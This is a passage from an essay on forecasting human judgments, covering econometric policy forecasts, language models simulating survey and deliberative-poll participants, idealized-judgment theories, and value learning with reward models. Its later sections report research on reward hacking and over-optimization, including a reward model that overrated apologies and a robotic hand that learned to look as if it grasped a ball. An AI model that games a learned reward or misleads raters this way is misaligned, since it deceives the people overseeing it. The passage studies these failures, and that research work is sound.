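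The researchers could also see the trial's results while developing the model. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* warns that such work is subject to "structural data mining", in which researchers try different assumptions until the model fits. Publishing the forecast before anyone knows the outcome is good protection against this.

### School choice in Boston

Pathak and Shi (2014), in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, predicted how families would choose schools under a reform of Boston's public schools. Families rank the schools they want, and an algorithm assigns the places. In 2014, the city changed which schools each family could rank. For a typical child entering K1, the first of two kindergarten years, the reform removed 16 options, added three and kept nine.

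Their main forecasts came from the same kind of model that McFadden had used, fitted to rankings from before the reform. They compared it with a simple rule that needed no fitting: children stay at their current school if they have one, then prefer a sibling's school, then a school with better test results, then a closer one. (Children learning English also prefer programs designed for them.)

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, report how accurate the forecasts were. The table gives the combined error across 14 neighborhoods in predicting a child's chance of getting into a good school. K2 is the second kindergarten year.

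| Forecast | K1, choice model | K1, simple rule | K2, choice model | K2, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made before the reform | 13% | 26% | 15% | 13% |
| Recalculated with the actual applicants | 5% | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| Also refitted to choices after the reform | 7% | – | 13% | – |

The choice model predicted much better than the simple rule for K1 but slightly worse for K2. The main problem was the forecast of who would apply. More children than expected continued from K1 to K2, fewer new families applied, and a new language test reduced the number of children who qualified for English-learner programs. With the actual applicants in place of the forecast ones, the choice model was clearly better for both grades. The simple rule became less accurate for K2, so its earlier success there came from errors that canceled out.

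Refitting the model to the new choices didn't reduce its error. This is good evidence that families' preferences stayed fairly stable, even though the city had also started showing them each school's quality tier online. The model's forecasts for individual children were much less accurate. Even with the actual applicants, it got 54 percent of first choices for K1 wrong, compared with 59 percent for the simple rule.

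The errors could have affected the city's decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight possible plans, using the refitted model with the actual applicants as the reference. The old choice model with the original applicant forecast reversed 16 percent of the comparisons between plans, and the simple rule reversed 32 percent. With the actual applicants, the old choice model reversed only 5 percent.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

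A survey experiment is a small intervention in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' average answers is an effect of the messages. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts of such effects correlated strongly with the real ones. They calculated each forecast as the difference between GPT-4's average answers after different messages.

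GPT-4 had a large advantage over the deli predictor because its training text includes reports of many experiments and people's explanations of why they changed their minds.

GPT-4's forecasts were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. The version of the study published in *Nature* covers 469 effects and found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated them. A health agency could still use such forecasts to choose the best of ten messages, but they could mislead it about whether any of the messages is worth the cost. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were also lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, although GPT-4 still did about as well as the combined forecasts of experts.

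Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found in *Can large language models help predict results* that GPT-4 predicted the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions about as well as 119 experts did. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, the experts' at 0.87, and those of the older GPT-3.5 at 0.07.

Field experiments, which measure behavior in everyday settings, are a harder test. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose between possible outcomes of published field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 was about 78 percent accurate and did worse on studies of gender or of non-Western countries. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70 percent of published experiments found the effect their designers expected, someone could score 70 percent by always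 predicting the expected effect.

GPT-4's training data may also have included reports of some of these experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* warns that a model may simply repeat known results, and that researchers can't easily rule this out for models that others have trained. The best check is to test a model on results that were still unpublished when its training ended. GPT-4 passed this check in Hewitt and colleagues' study, which rules out copying those results, but an unpublished experiment can still closely resemble published ones.

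Models are less reliable at predicting interactions, where an effect differs between groups or circumstances. For example, an apology might calm older customers but annoy younger ones. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. A forecaster who misses interactions may predict an average effect correctly and still be wrong about a new town with more young people.

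Training models on past experiments helps somewhat. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies absent from training, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36 percent better. However, a model can predict answers closely and still miss an experiment's effect. If 50 percent of people agree with a proposal before reading a message and 53 percent agree afterward, a forecast of 52 percent for both is within two points each time but predicts no effect.

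### Simulated individuals

Some researchers build digital twins, which are models meant to answer as particular people would. A team led by Joon Sung Park built about 1,000 of them and reported 85 percent accuracy on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. These questions concern existing attitudes, so a twin could answer them correctly by learning what someone thinks now, even if it could not predict how that person would react to a new law or new information.

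To test that, researchers could build the twins first, then give the real people new information and check whether each twin changes its answers as its human counterpart does. Comparing only the averages would be a weaker test, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Adding details such as age and nationality to the prompt doesn't seem to be enough, since in Binz and colleagues' study it made almost no difference to the forecasts of individual responses.

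van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider it unreliable to replace participants with simulated ones. They recommend combining a model's predictions with data from real people. For example, suppose a model predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 8 points in the whole population. In a small real experiment, the message raises support by 3 points, while the model predicts 6 for the same participants. A simple correction subtracts the error of 3 points from the larger forecast and gives an estimate of 5. This makes good use of a small sample, but somebody has to show real people the message first. It offers no correction for a condition that nobody can yet create.

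### Why some forecasts succeeded

The forecasts of BART and PROGRESA worked as well as they did partly because the researchers could describe the new condition using quantities that had already varied. Commuters had faced different fares and waits, and families had faced different child wages. In the deli example, apologies varied too, but mostly together with the type of request, so the data contained little information about the effect of an apology alone. Andrews and colleagues' random forests had a related problem with lotteries when the prizes had never varied in the training data.

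A forecaster also needs to predict the circumstances in which people will choose. A stable model of preferences wasn't enough in Boston, because the forecast of who would apply was wrong. A perfect simulator of each family would have made the same mistake if given the same list of applicants. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the participants and the message, which may be one reason language models predict their results well.

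Large policies are also harder to predict because people's responses affect one another. Todd and Wolpin's model assumes that children's wages stay the same. They point out that if a national program takes many children out of work, employers may offer higher wages, which would lead some families to send their children back to work. A trial in a few hundred villages might not reveal this, so even a forecast that matched the trial exactly could overestimate the effect of a national program.

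The BART, PROGRESA and Boston forecasts were all about choices. The survey experiments come closer to testing predictions of judgments, but they usually measure opinions right after people read something. If a city passed a law letting anyone with a quick question go to the front of a line, residents might judge the practice differently after five years, because they had come to see it as normal or had grown tired of waiting. A forecaster could publish a prediction before the law took effect and check it later, as Pathak and Shi did. But no later survey can check a prediction of what people would think if they were fully informed and perfectly careful.

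## Judgments people would make under ideal conditions

An idealized judgment is the judgment a person would make with full information, after careful reflection, or given some other specified improvement. One example is what fully informed residents would think of a law that lets anyone with a quick question go to the front of a line. Philosophers have used such judgments to define what is right or what is good for someone, and some AI researchers have proposed them as a goal for very powerful machines. The proposals differ in who does the judging and what makes the judge ideal.

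### From the ideal observer to a simulated person

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. The same observer judges for everybody, so actual people's wishes count only as facts he knows about.

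Full-information theories start from a particular person. In 1979 Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton added a second step in 1986, in which the informed version of a person considers what they would want their actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

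In 1994, Michael Smith treated the improved self as a fully rational adviser who must allow for the actual person's weaknesses. A man furious at losing a squash match might ideally walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but if he would probably hit his opponent once he got close, the best advice is to leave. Smith also made the much bolder prediction that fully rational people would converge on the same advice.

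In the procedure John Rawls described, a person starts with the judgments about particular cases that she trusts most and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing. If she believes in first come, first served but would let the man with the wallet through, she either amends the principle or changes her mind about him. She reaches reflective equilibrium when nothing needs further revision.

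The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, counts these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably share them.

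In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to define such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. In Christiano's version, a simulated person with an extremely powerful computer deliberates for as long as she needs, and her conclusion determines what the AI aims at. He didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but he knew of no earlier goal that was precise and didn't have obviously terrible consequences.

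### Why simulators seem to have the advantage

Nobody has ever been fully informed, so an outside predictor has no fully informed judgments to learn from. It could match every recorded opinion about lines and still not predict how those opinions would change after a century of thought.

A simulator that runs the human process accurately doesn't need examples of judgments made under ideal conditions to predict them. Someone can give it the facts, let it run and read its verdict, much as Heal imagined testing her own heart to learn about someone else's. These judgments give at least as strong a reason to prefer simulators as any other kind.

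The advantage may be hard to use, though, because simulating centuries of thought could take more computation than is feasible. Christiano's proposal only requires an AI to work out what the simulated person would probably conclude, not to run the simulation. The AI might then be predicting her from the outside, with no examples of her long-run conclusions to learn from.

### Whether one person could take in all the facts

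Full information about the line law would include how it feels to wait with a bad back and how it feels never to have had one. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no single person could take in everything that full-information theories require. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are possible. Someone who has lived several other lives can't experience that ignorance. Reading about that life may not be enough, because people often have to live through something to know what it is worth to them.

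Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that appreciating a way of life can also require a particular temperament. A version of a person who could appreciate both a hermit's life and a politician's, for instance, might be so unlike the actual person that it is unclear why that version's preferences should matter to him.

Unlike people, a machine could try running a separate copy of the same person through each experience and asking every copy for a verdict. But if the copy with a bad back rejects a law that the others accept, somebody has to decide how to combine the verdicts, and no copy has had all the experiences.

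### When the order of learning changes the verdict

Suppose Ruth is undecided about the line law. Before giving her verdict, she will spend one month working behind a deli counter, where she will see how little time quick questions take, and another on crutches, when every extra minute in line hurts. Positive numbers mean she favors the law. Each experience moves her by 4 points if it agrees with her current view or she doesn't have one yet, but by only 2 if it conflicts with her view, because she discounts it.

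| | Counter first | Crutches first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first month | +4 | −4 |
| After the second month | +2 | −2 |
| After repeating both months in the same order | +4 | −4 |

Ruth has the same two experiences in both cases, but she ends up supporting the law in one and opposing it in the other. More reflection doesn't resolve the difference, since repeating both months doubles the gap between the two versions of her from 4 points to 8.

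If Ruth's two experiences are evidence about a fact, such as how long the questions take, there is a good case that she made a mistake and that an ideal judge would give both their full weight. This is less convincing if her first month changed what she cares about, because someone who has come to value a smoothly running shop hasn't made a factual error when she gives less weight to discomfort. Full weights would also leave Ruth at 0, so she would reach no verdict.

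Yudkowsky expected path dependence. He wrote that if Fred had years of education, different possible versions of him would probably design different AIs. He used the term "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would want. If spread and inconsistency are too high, his AI leaves the question open, asks a programmer or shuts down. He also set a higher standard for pursuing a wish than for preventing something people would regret. These precautions make path dependence less dangerous, but they may leave the AI with no answer to many questions that divide people now.

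*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) offers a little evidence on whether the route matters in practice. Participants gave their views on policy before preparing for a group discussion, after preparing, and after the discussion. Those who prepared with an AI guiding their reflection reconsidered more than people in the two other conditions, but by the end, the overall change in opinion didn't differ between conditions. The main difference was that discussion brought the most extreme members of the AI-guided groups closer together. This is mildly reassuring about averages, though some individuals could still be like Ruth.

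### Small errors over a long run

An almost perfect simulator might still go wrong if it runs for long enough. Suppose each simulated day of thought increases any difference between the simulator and the real person by 2 percent. After a week the difference has grown by 15 percent, which would be hard to notice if it started tiny. After a year it has grown about 1,400-fold. If each day shrinks the difference by 2 percent instead, less than a thousandth of it is left after a year. So a simulator could pass every one-week test and still be useless over longer periods.

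Christiano discusses a similar condition in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, which is that checking one's reasoning helps only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. He is optimistic that adults can meet this condition by going over their reasoning in great detail. But he admits that the same process wouldn't much improve a four-year-old's opinions about political economy, and that adults may be missing something too.

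Convergence doesn't prove that a simulation has worked. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in groups of six. On six of seven questions, the groups ended up close together whether the agents had all started on one side, all on the other, or split evenly. This shared endpoint isn't necessarily the citizens' considered judgment.

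However, when the agents couldn't see each other's contributions, the groups ended in nearly the same place. They also ended on the side that most of the agents had chosen in a survey before the debate, and those survey answers had matched real Korean opinion poorly. The agents' convergence therefore probably reflects the language model's own leanings more than anything about Koreans.

### Choosing the idealization

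Every proposal for ideal conditions leaves choices open, such as how long Ruth thinks, whom she talks to, and whether the anger she feels while on crutches counts as insight or bias. If she were estimating the length of a line, researchers could choose the procedure that gave the most accurate estimates. But if the right answer about the law is whatever the ideal procedure produces, they have no separate answer to check the procedure against.

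Ruth could choose the procedure herself, but she may have no settled view about procedures, or a view she would later regret. Asking an idealized Ruth to choose is circular, because someone must first decide how to idealize her. Her approval of the procedure afterward isn't enough either, because sufficiently effective brainwashing would also secure it.

Even a perfect simulator of Ruth wouldn't solve this problem, because it would correctly predict +2 for one order and −2 for the other. An outside predictor also needs someone to specify the conditions before it can forecast anything.

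### Learning how judgments change

A defender of outside predictors can reply that people improve their judgments a little all the time as they learn facts and hear arguments, and that researchers can record these changes. A model could learn how judgments change and extend the pattern to people who know more and have thought longer.

Outside prediction works well in the easiest cases. Anyone who knows that Fred wants the diamond, and that it is in box B, can predict without simulating him that he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some values from other values, in addition to inferring them from behavior. For example, if Ruth thinks that people in pain shouldn't have to wait, a predictor can expect her to let a man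 go first once she learns about his bad back. Such inferences are less useful when an experience changes a person's basic values.

Yudkowsky used "distance" as a rough scale for how far people's idealized judgments are from their current ones. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the idealized judgment if someone explained it to them. At a medium distance, they would agree only after a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Fred's choice of box B is at a short distance, and there is plenty of data on such cases.

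Extending a trend far beyond the observations is risky. For example, residents' support for the line law might be 50 percent at first, 56 percent after one day of study and 59 percent after two. If each further day has half the effect of the day before, support will level off at 62 percent. If each adds another 3 points, support will reach 80 percent on the ninth day. Both forecasts fit all three observations, just as the straight and bent curves both fit the answers about short delays at the deli.

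Christiano's essay on Arbital describes a more ambitious scheme, in which a person and a predictor produce the missing data together. The person takes a few days to answer a question and can ask the predictor about any related question on the way. Let *J* be the predictor's answers and *R*ᴶ the answers she reaches with its help. Her judgment is fully considered, in Christiano's sense, when

$$J = R^J$$

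At that point, further reflection with the predictor's help changes nothing. For example, to find out whether White can win a chess game, a person asks the predictor about the position after each possible move. If the predictor's answers are right, the person's own answer will be too.

In about 99 percent of cases, the predictor answers alone. In the rest, the person also works out the answer to a training question, and the predictor learns from it. Christiano noticed that a kind of distribution shift can make this fail. If the training questions are random strings of text, nearly all of them are meaningless, so the predictor could get 99.999 percent right and still be wrong about every real question. So he has the predictor generate training questions like the ones people ask.

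The scheme is clever because it turns an idealized judgment into something an outside predictor can learn from examples. But it assumes a very powerful predictor, and a stable answer isn't always a good one. For example, an answer that made the person repeat it in response to every question would also satisfy the equation.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

Deliberative polls offer data on how judgments change. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them at Stanford in the 1980s. Researchers poll a representative group, give its members information and time to discuss an issue, then poll them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to find out what the public would think if it could consider the issue more deeply. Participants often learn facts, and their average opinion can change substantially.

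Information and deliberation don't always change the balance of opinion much. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, 57.0 percent initially favored resuming. This rose to 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2 percent after a three-day session.

Average opinion can stay stable while individual opinions change a lot. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. The support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted opinion change (coefficient 1.60), especially when arguments were well justified. A participant's considered judgment may therefore depend partly on who else took part in the discussion, which is another form of path dependence.

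Jang and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the Korean poll. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated. The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion |
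|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, and they missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. A prediction that the panel wouldn't change its mind would have missed by 2.2 points, but it would have used the panel's real first answers, which the agents had to guess. When the researchers told each agent its respondent's first answer, the models still missed by 5 to 16 points, and most of the improvement came from agents taking the side they had been told. The agents' debates were also much thinner than the real session, which had experts and moderators.

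*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) made a similar comparison using America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 voters received balanced briefings and deliberated. Five questions measured their opinion of the opposing party's supporters, such as whether those people think clearly. The voters became less hostile by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the five models made their simulated voters less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times the change in the real voters. DeepSeek V3's simulated voters hardly changed, and GPT-5.1's became more hostile by 0.50. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate as DeepSeek V3 and much more accurate than the other models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models had only read the briefings, whereas the real voters had also talked to each other. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced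 the briefings with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, GPT-5.1's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's simulated voters both became less hostile by 0.75, so at least some of the models' changes were not caused by the arguments.

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 12 of the 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Real people seldom react against information in this way. Wali and Tayyab cite a study by Wood and Porter that found essentially no such reaction among 10,100 participants across 52 issues.

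These results count against prompting a language model to play a citizen who deliberates. They are weaker evidence about outside predictors, because neither team trained a model on people's answers before and after earlier polls. Such a model might at least learn that average opinions sometimes barely change.

### How far the data reach

Even a perfect forecast of a deliberative poll would fall well short of predicting the judgments people would make under ideal conditions. Participants have days rather than years to think, and they learn only some of the relevant facts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that participants choose from options the organizers set in advance, although most policy problems are open-ended. A fully informed resident might reject both the line law and the old rule and suggest a separate counter for questions.

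Polls probably cover the short distances on Yudkowsky's scale and the shortest of the medium ones. They provide no data on judgments that people today would find incomprehensible.

Researchers could measure how quickly forecasts get worse as people deliberate for longer. They could fit an outside predictor to one-day deliberations, then compare its forecasts and a simulator's with what people think after three days and after a month. If either method failed at three days, there would be little reason to trust it for a year. If it succeeded at a month, a forecast for two months would be more believable, but a forecast for a century would still depend on untested assumptions.

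## What value learning would need from a predictor of human judgment

Value learning means inferring from human behavior and statements what goals an artificial system should have. A system could use a predictor of human judgment to do this by considering many possible actions, predicting how people would rate each one, and taking the one with the highest predicted rating. Researchers usually choose the cases when they test a predictor, but here the cases come from the system's search, which favors actions that the predictor rates higher than people would.

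Suppose a deli owner uses a predictor of human judgment to pick the best of 10,000 possible rules for the line. Some of the top-ranked rules will be good, and others will rank highly because the predictor overrates them. If the predictor has learned to associate apologies with acceptance, the winning rule may require everybody to apologize constantly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a model trained to score chatbot responses learned to give high scores to those containing apologies.

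### Picking the best of *n* options

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. In its simplest example, quoted on the page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

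Now let the options differ. Each option's true value *V* and the predictor's error *Z* are independent and standard normal, and the predicted score is *S* = *V* + *Z*. The average true value of an option with score *s* is then

$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

On average, half of any high score is error. If *a*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, which grows roughly like √(2 ln *n*), the highest-scoring of *n* options has an average score of √2 *a*ₙ and an average true value of *a*ₙ/√2.

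Errors with the density 2/(π(1 + *z*²)²) also have a standard deviation of 1, but their tails are much heavier. About one in 300 is larger than 5 in either direction, compared with one in 1.7 million for normal errors.

| Options searched | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, heavy tails | True value, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
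| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 80.8 | 0.1 |

With normal errors, the scores are always twice as high as they should be, but searching more still finds better options. The highest-scoring of a million options is hardly better than one picked at random when the errors have heavy tails, because its score comes mostly from an enormous error. Both predictors have a mean squared error of 1 on randomly chosen options, so they would look equally good on a test that used only this average.

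*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the selected option's true value without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the selected option's true value falls back to the average as selection gets stronger. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than a random choice if they depend on true value and vary most among bad options.

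Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. With normal errors, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. With the heavy-tailed errors, a score of 3 indicates a true value of about 1.5 and a score of 10 only about 0.4, so the owner should prefer the option with the lower score. But to do this he has to know how common extreme errors are, and an ordinary test set contains few of them.

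### Over-optimization of reward models

Developers of language models face this problem with reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carried out the first systematic study of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model's responses against the smaller models, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

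They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the responses have moved from those the language model gave at first. For picking the best of *n* responses, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The judge's score *R* followed one curve for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to score well:

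$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak when choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

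Reward models differ from the predictors psychologists build. They usually rank chatbot responses on a scale with no natural zero, rather than forecast what share of people would accept an act. The judge in these experiments is often another model or a check for correct answers. So the results are good evidence about what selection does to a learned score, but weaker evidence about how well anyone can predict moral judgments.

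*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain over all search sizes grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40 percent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 responses. The standard model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the three, but the judge gave those responses the lowest.

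But severe failures are not universal. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question, and checked whether the chosen answer was correct. High-scoring answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In the worst one, the top-scoring program of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they tested mostly seemed to have light tails.

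Reward models are also sensitive to changes in their inputs. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the formats of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent, apparently because it had relied partly on the format. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which mostly uses new questions from real users, leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the older version. That drop overstates the effect of new questions, because models must choose among four answers instead of two.

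### Accuracy on the options the system proposes

A predictor for value learning first has to be accurate about the options that the system's search selects. Researchers can test this by letting the system search, showing people the options it rates highest, and comparing their judgments with the predictions. They should repeat the test with larger searches, since a small one can miss a rare error. If the predictor badly overrates one option in 10,000, a search of 100 options has a 1 percent chance of including one, and a search of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance.

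An ordinary accuracy test is still useful. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and the quality of the response each model picked as the best of 16. Gui and colleagues' measure of accuracy among the highest scores predicted where limiting the search would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. But in reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high benchmark scores often failed when they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

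Theory-free predictors are most likely to be wrong where they have little training data, and a search can easily lead to such cases. More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training can miss the best behavior even with unlimited data, because the reward model is trained on different responses from those the optimized system later produces.

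The theory in a hybrid predictor can rule out some absurd forecasts, but a search for the best-rated option could exploit errors in the part that estimates the facts of the case. If a language model estimates the harm and an equation turns that estimate into a verdict, the search may pick an option whose harm the language model underestimates. A simulator with the right process and inputs would avoid both problems. But if its inputs leave out thirst or embarrassment, the search will favor options that look good only because those inputs are missing.

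### Knowing when to ask

The predictor should also recognize cases outside its competence, so that the system can ask people about them. One method is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three predictors give one rule scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and give another 1, 2 and 9. The second rule has the higher average, 4 compared with 3. A cautious system could subtract the standard deviation from each average, which gives 2.9 for the first rule and −0.4 for the second. It would then choose the first rule, or ask people about the second.

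However, predictors trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which makes their agreement misleading. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a finding that ensembles of such predictors reduce over-optimization without eliminating it. Researchers can test a warning signal by asking people about flagged and unflagged cases among those the search scored highest, and the most important result is how many large errors were not flagged.

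A hybrid provides an extra signal, because its theory and its learning algorithm may make different predictions. A simulator may have no signal if its inputs don't indicate that something is missing. People have this problem too. The new mothers, for example, overrated how well they understood other new mothers.

### Staying correctable

People's answers help only if the predictor learns from them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new judgments and retraining the reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning. If the coefficients stay the same, the final score rises by

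$$\beta d \ln k$$

Two rounds add 0.69β*d*, but it takes four rounds to add the same amount again and eight to add it a third time. Retraining also doesn't change the ordinary selection of noise, which shows up in α.

Researchers could test whether a predictor can be corrected by introducing a known error, supplying a few human judgments that contradict it, and checking the predictions in related cases. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that customers will object to a man who walks to the front of a line to hand in a lost wallet. After the correction, it should also predict that they will accept a woman who does the same with a lost phone, but not that they will accept everyone who walks to the front.

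A theory-free predictor is easy to retrain, but retraining may correct only cases with similar wording. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, though, its average loss of accuracy on altered chat examples fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. In a hybrid, changing one weight can correct a whole group of forecasts, but changing weights won't help if the theory has no variable for the wallet's owner. A failed forecast from a simulator doesn't show whether the inputs or the process was wrong. If developers just adjust the simulator until it matches people's answers, it gradually becomes an outside predictor.

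### Predicting disagreement

Reward models typically give each option a score and turn the difference between two scores into a probability, with the same formula that Agrawal and colleagues used for the Moral Machine. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. That could mean that nobody cares much which rule the deli adopts, or that half the customers strongly favor one rule and half the other. A system that chooses rules for everyone needs to distinguish these cases.

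An average can also hide poor forecasts for a minority, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. If a predictor gets 80 percent of judgments right for nine-tenths of customers but only 30 percent for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 75 percent. Researchers can check for this by collecting many judgments of each case and scoring the whole predicted distribution of judgments separately for each group.

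*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested reward models on an easier task, picking the answer that fits a preference the user states. Each request called for one of four styles of answer, such as a formal legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 models picked the right answer 49 percent of the time, compared with an average of 25 percent for guessing. Language models wrote the requests and answers, so the results provide little evidence about disagreements between real people.

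A theory-free predictor can learn distributions of answers if its training data contain them, and a hybrid can vary a theory's weights from person to person. A simulator has to simulate many different people, which the language models playing Korean citizens did poorly.

### Stating the target

Developers also have to state whether the predictor should forecast people's actual judgments, their informed judgments or the ones they would reach after reflection. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people intend. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A predictor of the raters' actual judgments should give the hand a high score, while a predictor of informed judgments should give it a low one.

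To test an informed target, researchers can show people the hand from another angle before asking them. For reflective judgments, they can test only short periods of reflection, such as a day of study and discussion. They should fix the procedure in advance so that they can't choose the one that favors the predictor.

A theory-free predictor forecasts whatever kind of judgment its labels record. With a hybrid, developers can sometimes change which kind of judgment it forecasts by changing the inputs. In the fishing problem, for instance, replacing people's own estimates of the consequences with accurate ones might give a better forecast of what they would say if they knew the facts. Developers can also give a simulator extra facts, but someone has to choose which facts to include and in what order.

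### Whether value learning needs a simulator

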